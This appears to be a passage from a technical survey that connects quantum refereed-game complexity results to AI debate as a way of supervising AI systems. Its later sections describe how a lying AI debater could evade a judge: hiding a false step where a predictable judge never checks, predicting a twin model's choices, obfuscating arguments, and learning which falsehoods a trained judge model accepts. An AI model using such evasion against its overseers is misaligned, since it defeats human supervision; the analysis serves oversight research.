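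Ghosh and Watrous found better bounds for two restricted versions. In the first, the yes-prover must send a classical message, which it may choose at random. A short list of messages can again replace the yes-prover's mixed strategy. If the no-prover sends m qubits, 72(m + 2) messages are enough, which is 7,344 messages for 100 qubits.

Once the list is fixed, the no-prover's best chance of winning is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with 2ᵐ rows. To estimate it, Ghosh and Watrous add up the 2m-th powers of all the eigenvalues. The sum is at most (2/9)ᵐ if every eigenvalue is at most 1/3, and at least (4/9)ᵐ if any eigenvalue is at least 2/3. Comparing the sum with (3/9)ᵐ is a problem in PP, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of an exponentially large set of strings pass an easily checked test. The restricted game is therefore in ∃·PP, where a yes-answer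 has a short proof that a PP computation can check.

In the second version, both provers send quantum states, but the referee measures the yes-prover's state first and uses the result to choose how to measure the other. The resulting class lies inside P·PP, which contains the problems where the answer is yes exactly when a majority of strings pass a test in PP. The upper bounds for both versions belong to the counting hierarchy, which is built from PP and lies inside PSPACE. Ghosh and Watrous left open whether all of QRG(1) lies in the counting hierarchy.

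Grewal and Yirka (2024), in *The Entangled Quantum Polynomial Hierarchy Collapses*, showed that QRG(1) is also the class of problems decided by a kind of open quantum debate. The provers take turns sending quantum states, and each knows the density matrix of everything its opponent has sent. A prover may entangle its new state with its own earlier ones. Polynomially many moves give PSPACE in a classical open debate, but no more than QRG(1) in this quantum one.

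The matching game, which the no-prover always wins in a classical open debate, shows why. In the quantum debate, the yes-prover can send the state of a coin toss. The no-prover knows the state but not the outcome of the referee's measurement, so the value is 1/2, as with private channels. By the minimax theorem, the order of two successive moves then doesn't matter. The yes-prover's last move can swap with the no-prover's and merge with the yes-prover's previous move. Repeating this leaves each prover with one move.

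This argument needs mixed states. A pure state is one that isn't a probabilistic mixture, and an average of two pure states usually isn't pure, so the minimax theorem fails if the provers may send only pure states. *On the Pure Quantum Polynomial Hierarchy and Quantified Hamiltonian Complexity* (Grewal and Rudolph, 2025) proves that a debate with one pure state from each prover can decide everything in QMA(2), where two cooperating provers send the referee states that are not entangled with each other. It also proves that such a debate can decide only problems in NEXP. As in classical games, forbidding the provers to randomize may make a game harder to solve.

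### Two messages with a single prover

A classical referee with one prover loses much of its power if it can exchange only a few messages. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026) notes that any constant number of messages greater than one gives the class AM, which lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If AM contained PSPACE, the hierarchy would collapse to that level.

Alexei Kitaev and John Watrous showed in 2000 that three messages can replace any polynomial number in a quantum interactive proof, and QIP was later proved equal to PSPACE. For two messages, *Two-message quantum interactive proofs are in PSPACE* (Jain, Upadhyay and Watrous, 2009) proves the upper bound, and *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (Liu, 2026) proves the matching lower bound, so QIP(2) = PSPACE.

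| Game, with bounded error | Classical messages | Quantum messages |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, one question and answer | AM | PSPACE |
| One prover, polynomially many rounds | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Competing provers, no questions | S₂ᴾ | contains QMA, inside PSPACE |
| Competing provers, one round | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Competing provers, polynomially many rounds | EXP | EXP |

Adding an opponent raises the referee's power from AM to PSPACE when there is a single round of classical messages, but doesn't increase it when the messages are quantum.

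Liu's proof starts from the sum-check protocol for quantified formulas, in which each round replaces a claim about one polynomial with a claim about the next. Liu packs all the rounds into a sampler, a small randomized program that works as follows:

1. Its input names a round, a point and a short polynomial g, which is supposed to be the prover's honest reply in that round.
2. The sampler draws a random value v and forms the claim that the round's polynomial has the value v at that point.
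3. If v is exactly the value that g supports, the sampler outputs the next round's claim instead, at a new random point on g. Otherwise it outputs the claim it formed.
4. In the final round, it computes the true value itself. If v is correct, the sampler goes back to the start and outputs the claim that the formula is true.

If the formula is true and the inputs are honest and uniformly random, correct claims always lead to correct claims, and the output is uniform over all possible claims. If the formula is false, every correct claim in the final round leads to a false one at the start. The other rounds can't replace these lost correct claims, because a false claim leads to a correct one with probability at most 2/q, where q is the size of the field. Inputs that avoid the final round don't make the output uniform either, because too few of the outputs would then concern that round. For any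 distribution of inputs, the output differs from uniform by at least some η, which shrinks only polynomially with the length of the formula.

The referee tests for this with one question. It prepares EPR pairs, keeps one qubit from each pair and sends the others to the prover. The kept qubits represent the sampler's output, and the prover must return a superposition of inputs and random seeds that would have produced that output. The referee then runs the sampler backwards and checks that the seed and output qubits have returned to their starting states.

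A lying prover can't alter the qubits that the referee kept, which look uniformly random on their own. To pass with certainty, it would need a distribution of inputs that gives a uniform output, and no such distribution exists for a false formula. Its chance of passing is at most 1 − η²/2.

For a formula with a total of 44 variables and gates, Liu's bound gives an η of about 1 in 34 million, so the referee would need on the order of 10¹⁵ parallel copies to make the error small. The number of copies still grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. True formulas always pass, which is consistent with Liu and Vidick (2026). Two months earlier, their paper *Achieving perfect completeness for one- and two-message quantum proof systems* showed that every two-message quantum proof has a version that never rejects a true input.

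Liu used large language models at every stage of the work, from the first exploration to the writing, and substantially revised the final manuscript.

The referee's question in this protocol consists only of halves of EPR pairs, which Liu calls quantum public coins. If the referee sends ordinary random bits instead, two-message quantum proofs decide the class QAM. Liu notes that QAM can't equal PSPACE unless the counting hierarchy collapses.

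A single quantum prover is enough to reach EXP if the threshold is exact. *Quantum interactive proofs with weak error bounds* (2010) proves this for referees that may accept true and false inputs with almost the same probability. The difference can be doubly exponentially small, as in the exact one-round games. Classical referees with one prover stay at PSPACE under the same rule.

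## Concealed judge randomness in AI debate

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person decides which is right. The debaters correspond to the provers in a refereed game, and the judge to the referee. Since a referee who keeps secrets from the provers can decide every problem in EXP, a judge might be able to settle harder questions by hiding random choices from the debaters. The theorems support this only when the judge questions the debaters privately over many rounds, which would be hard to reproduce with trained models.

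### One transcript for both debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training the debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against a copy of itself. Both debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then reads the debate and picks the winner. The method depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

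To estimate what such debates could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm. The debate then becomes the formula game, and with optimal play it can decide every problem in PSPACE. For example, one debater might state how many primes are below a 100-digit number, then split the range in half and give a count for each half. Its opponent picks the half with the false count. After about 330 splits, the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime.

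The analogy assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that both debaters read the same transcript, since the opponent has to see a false count to challenge it. The judge tosses no coins. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater see the numbers inside the other's neural network (its activations) from earlier turns. This would bring the game closer to perfect information, the opposite of what private channels do.

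### Random choices in later protocols

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which honest debaters need only polynomial time. One debater writes out a long computation that may include many human judgements, its opponent names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Both debaters read every message, and the basic version uses no randomness.

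A second version allows for people who answer the same question differently on different occasions. At each step, the first debater states the probability p that the next bit is 1, and the two debaters then generate a random number together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The bit is 1 if p is at least the resulting number. That number is uniformly random as long as one debater picks its number uniformly at random, so neither can control it alone.

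*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments. For example, a debater might claim that the product of two large primes is itself prime, and argue for this by dividing the possible factors into intervals and claiming that each interval contains no factor. Both debaters can tell from a standard test that the number is not prime, but to find an interval for which the claim is false, they would have to factor the number, which may be infeasible.

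In this protocol, the opponent acts as an estimator, assigning probabilities to the possible answers instead of having to find the false claim. The protocol draws random answers from these probabilities only after the estimator has stated them, so the estimator can't adapt them to the result. The other debater, the prover, earns rewards for showing that the estimates are wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent choose a sub-claim at random after the first debater has committed to an answer for every sub-claim. In the formal model of *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), all messages are open and the judge uses its random numbers only to reach the verdict. In the protocol for EXP, the referee sends the two provers related secret questions. The judge does not do this in any of these debate protocols.

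Randomness matters more with one prover than in a debate. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, note that with one prover, a verifier who tosses no coins, or who never accepts a false claim, can decide only problems in NP. In a debate, the opponent can find the errors that a verifier with one prover would need random tests to catch.

### Four things a judge could conceal

The table shows what the theorems give for each design, assuming bounded error and debaters with unlimited computing power and perfect recall.

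| What the debaters can't see | Problems decided |
|---|---|
| The judge's coins, on an open transcript | PSPACE |
| Each other's questions and answers, one round | PSPACE |
| Each other's questions and answers, many rounds, public coins | PSPACE |
| Each other's questions and answers, many rounds, private coins | EXP |
| The other's current answer, with all earlier answers open | PSPACE (inferred) |
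| Which step the judge will check, on an open transcript | PSPACE |

#### Coins hidden until the end

A counting argument over the judge's coin strings shows that hiding the coins doesn't let an open debate settle harder problems. But hiding them can reduce how much the judge has to read if the debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, as in the debate systems of Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues.

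#### Private questions

Private questioning reaches EXP only with secret coins and many rounds. One possible objection is that a human judge is a black box, so a protocol can ask the person questions but can't translate their judgement into a polynomial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe Feige and Kilian's techniques for shortening PSPACE protocols as non-relativizing, meaning they may fail when the computation consults a black box.

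This objection doesn't rule out the EXP result, because RG = EXP still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle with questions of polynomial length. Kol and Raz's version of the protocol is harder to adapt because it represents every AND, OR and NOT gate as a formula over a finite field, and there is no obvious formula for a step such as "a reader would find this clause misleading".

A simpler way to go beyond PSPACE is cross-examination, in which the judge or a debater questions a fresh copy of a debater. Like a forgetful prover, the copy can't see the earlier messages, including the debater's own answers. With a language model, this only requires removing those messages from its input. The 2023 paper credits Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with showing that cross-examination extends debate to all of NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Since NEXP contains EXP,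 isolating copies adds at least as much power in theory as asking private questions.

In its last step, prover-estimator debate asks an isolated copy of the prover for basic facts, without showing it the rest of the debate. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether full cross-examination can be added to this protocol without bringing back obfuscated arguments, and whether techniques from multi-prover proofs would help.

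#### Simultaneous answers

Irving and colleagues suggested that both debaters could speak at once, so that neither has the advantage of going first or last. They warned that this might make the game noisier or harder to learn. Simultaneous play can also require mixed strategies, as the matching game does.

A single simultaneous exchange is enough for EXP with an exact threshold. With bounded error, debates with simultaneous answers seem to stay in PSPACE if both debaters see all the earlier exchanges, though this is an inference from the algorithms for shorter games. Both debaters know the same things before each exchange, so each exchange can be treated as a separate payoff table, and multiplicative weights can estimate the table's value in polynomial memory. A search can therefore work back from the end of the debate, provided it estimates each table accurately enough to keep the total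 error small.

#### A hidden choice of step

The judge can also conceal which step of an argument it will check. This choice has to stay secret only until the debater has committed to the whole argument, so a public random draw afterwards would work just as well. In the protocol for EXP, by contrast, the referee's test points must stay secret while the provers are answering questions that depend on them.

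An opponent that knows which step is false can point to it, and the judge then needs only one check. Random checks are useful when neither the judge nor the opponent can find the error, as in an obfuscated argument.

### Spot-checking a long argument

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of them false, and the conclusion depends on every step. The debater commits to the argument, and the judge then checks 10 steps chosen at random. The chance of finding the false step is 10/1,000, or 1%.

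Suppose also that an honest debater gains nothing, an undetected lie earns G and a detected lie costs F. Lying doesn't pay on average if

0.99G − 0.01F < 0,

so the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. If the debate has only a winner and a loser, with a gain and a penalty of equal size, the chance of detection must be above 50%. The judge would then have to check more than 500 of the 1,000 steps.

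If the debater could change its argument after learning which steps the judge will check, it could move the false step elsewhere and never be caught. An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows the value of commitment in a simpler setting. Two programs debated which digit was in an image, revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time when it didn't.

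Random checks work much better if a false conclusion requires many false steps. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps have to be false, 10 checks find at least one about 65% of the time, and 30 checks do so about 96% of the time. If an error-spreading code made every false argument fail at least half of all possible checks, 10 random checks would miss the lie with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. The penalty would then only have to exceed 1/1,023 of the gain.

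### Can arguments in words spread their errors?

Low-degree extensions spread errors in this way for formal computations, but nobody has shown how to encode ordinary-language arguments so that their errors spread too. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no general solution exists for a single prover and a black-box judge. If the outcome depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier may have to check them all.

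Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. One is a black box whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, which seems unlikely for human judgement. The other is a robust computation, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The verifier then needs a number of checks roughly proportional to 1/ε. In one of their protocols, the prover first sends checksums of all the questions and answers, so it can't change them after learning which ones the verifier will check.

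They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But repeating each step separately would not be enough to expose a liar. If the argument with 1,000 steps asked three questions about each step, a liar could get one step wrong by giving just two false answers out of 3,000. Ten random checks would then find a false answer only about 0.7% of the time, less often than without the repetition. Repetition protects against occasional honest mistakes, but exposing a deliberate lie requires redundancy that connects different parts of the argument.

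#### Arguments that depend on a majority

Li, Xun and colleagues studied arguments in which this kind of redundancy comes from the structure of the evidence. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 studies support it, and a debater names 66 that he says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies support it, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has a chance of at least 17 in 66, or about 26%, of finding an error.

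If the debater says that only 50 studies support the claim, one false statement may be enough to change the result, and a random pick may find it only 2% of the time. The protocol guards against such fragile arguments by limiting a measure called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A debater whose argument exceeds the limit loses. If the opponent picks sub-claims at random with suitable probabilities, it picks a false one at least 1/ρ of the time. The value of ρ is at most 4 for the argument with 66 studies, 50 for the one with 50, and 1,000 for the argument with 1,000 necessary steps.

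The debaters repeat this process for the chosen sub-claim until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. If the limit is 4 and there are three levels, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a lie, and 191 independent debates have at least a 95% chance. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take 970,299 human judgements.

Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that this method is close to the best possible if the protocol can use human judgement only as a black box. To be right at least two-thirds of the time about the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, the judge and the opponent would need at least 334 human judgements between them. This limit assumes that the final human judgements are about different questions. It holds even if the judge randomizes in secret, chooses each check in light of earlier results and questions the first debater at length.

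Concealing the judge's coins therefore doesn't get around the limit. The result is consistent with the theorems about unlimited provers because it also counts the opponent's requests for human judgements. An opponent who already knows which step is false can still name it.

#### Evidence in both directions

Some lies in ordinary language do require further lies. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater truthfully says that a photograph shows a cat and points to its green eye. The liar says that the photograph shows a dog playing in grass, and that the green spot is a blade of grass. The honest debater can reply that the blade should then continue above or below the spot, so the liar has to make further false claims about nearby pixels. In an obfuscated argument about prime factors, by contrast, every claim may be true except those about one or two intervals.

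AISI lists as an open problem whether the error-correction theorems for computation have counterparts for natural language. It also warns that pieces of evidence from the same source can seem independent. If the 66 studies all relied on one faulty dataset, the argument would look robust but would not be. Random checks could miss this if they examined each study only in isolation.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

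The honest provers in the protocol for EXP need exponential time, which no trained model has. For debates with a black box, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proves that if the honest opponent is efficient, the debate can be turned into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees. A judge could in principle run efficient debaters itself, so the benefit of debate with realistic models is the work it saves the judge.

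Doubly-efficient debate reduces the number of human judgements to a constant without private questions, but the constant can be large. In the version with varying human answers, the published formula gives on the order of ten million human judgements for a single disputed step, even if the final result is no more sensitive to errors than any single answer. The theorem is important because this number doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The protocol in *Refereed Learning* handles a narrower task, choosing the better of two models, and needs only one correct answer from outside.

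Judging from how the encoding works, secret evaluation points probably wouldn't help honest debaters against obfuscated arguments. In the example with prime factors, the encoded table would have a 1 for each interval that contains a factor and a 0 for the rest. Its low-degree extension is a weighted sum of all the entries, so computing the value at a random point generally requires knowing which entries are 1. An honest debater who can't factor the number couldn't answer the judge's question.

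Prover-estimator debate lets a debater express uncertainty instead, but the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The proven bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level, which is about a billion for 10 sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a good estimator exists, but the method in their proof takes exponential time, so training would have to find one another way.

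### Copies that predict each other

Irving and colleagues suggested using the same weights for both debaters so that they would be equally strong. In the refereed-game theorems, each prover may know the other's strategy, including the probabilities it uses, but not the results of the other's random draws.

Two copies of a model could violate this condition in the matching game. If the yes-prover always chose its most likely output, the no-prover could run the same model on the yes-prover's input, predict the bit and send the opposite one. The yes-prover would then lose every time instead of half the time. To prevent this, each debater would need random numbers from a source that the other can't read or reproduce.

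The protocol for EXP should be less vulnerable because its honest provers follow fixed plans and the referee's secret points don't depend on either model's weights. Sharing activations would undo this protection, since a debater could use them to work out what the judge had asked its opponent.

### Judges whose checks can be guessed

A person who tries to choose steps at random may have habits that a debater can learn. Suppose a debate has 1,000 steps, and the judge always picks 10 from the 100 that look most doubtful. A debater who can tell which 100 those are can put its false step among the other 900, where the judge will never find it.

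No way of choosing 10 of the 1,000 steps beats a uniform random choice against a liar who knows the judge's method. The steps' probabilities of being checked add up to 10, so at least one step has a probability of 1% or less, and the liar can put the false claim there. Letting a random number generator choose the steps is therefore safer.

Selecting steps at random doesn't help if the judge would accept the false step after reading it. The lying debater may also be able to predict the judge's opinions, especially if the judge is a program. Irving and colleagues proposed training models to predict human verdicts because human time is expensive. A debater trained against such a model could learn which false statements the model accepts, even if the debater couldn't predict which steps the model would examine.

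### Training debaters to randomize

A theorem about optimal mixed strategies doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, until one starts lying again and wins. Training against earlier versions of the opponent may help, but Irving and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to work.

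Methods such as multiplicative weights give guarantees about the average of all the strategies used during training, but a developer usually deploys only the final model. To use the average strategy, the developer would have to keep many versions of the model and choose one at random for each debate, or train one model to imitate the mixture.

Another difficulty is that spot checks rarely catch anything. With a 1% chance of detection, 100 dishonest debates in a row go undetected about 37% of the time. If the penalty is 100 times the gain from lying, G, a liar loses an average of 0.01G per debate, while the result of a single debate varies by about 10G. It would take around a million debates to see from the average result that lying loses. With a penalty of 200G, a few hundred debates would be enough. The penalty should therefore be well above the minimum of 99G.

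The 2025 paper makes a similar point about recursive debates. If an argument has q sub-claims at each of d levels and the opponent chooses among them at random, it may take about q^d debates to catch a single lie. Prover-estimator debate reduces this to about ρ^d for stable arguments, but its guarantee covers average performance over many questions. It also requires the estimator to adapt to the prover's current strategy, so the paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update during training.

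The protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty because the opponent calculates the probabilities for its random choice by linear programming instead of learning them through self-play. The honest strategy also works for each debater whatever the other does, which the authors expect to make training more stable.

### The cost to transparency

An open transcript lets each debater challenge what the other has said. If the judge questions the debaters in private, an honest debater can't point out lies in answers it hasn't seen. In the protocol for EXP, the referee finds lies itself by comparing polynomials. A human judge comparing two private accounts in ordinary language has no such test and loses the honest debater's help. Outsiders also can't check during the debate whether the judge is treating both sides fairly.

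One possible reply is to commit to the random choices in advance and reveal them later. It could work as follows:

1. Before the debate, the judge draws a random number s and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. This is a code that hides s but prevents the judge from changing it later.
2. Each debater publishes a random number of its own.
3. The judge adds the three numbers, drops the whole part and uses the result to choose its questions or checks.
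4. After the verdict, the judge reveals s, and anyone can check that it made the right choices.

For example, if s is 0.35 and the debaters publish 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.65, so the judge might check step 650 out of 1,000. The debaters can't predict the result because they don't know s, and the judge can't choose it because it fixed s before seeing their numbers. If the judge secretly told s to the debater that publishes last, that debater could control the result, so the debaters should also commit to their numbers before either reveals one. The rules would also have to specify what happens if the judge refuses to reveal s. Otherwise, the judge could cancel any debate whose random choices it disliked.

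This procedure allows an audit of the judge's choices after the debate, but it doesn't let a debater respond to hidden statements during the debate. The judge could publish the private answers along with s and allow an appeal, as long as it used new random numbers for any further questions. Publishing the answers would also give future debaters more examples of how the judge evaluates arguments. They could learn which kinds of false statements it tends to believe, even though new random numbers would keep its choice of steps unpredictable.
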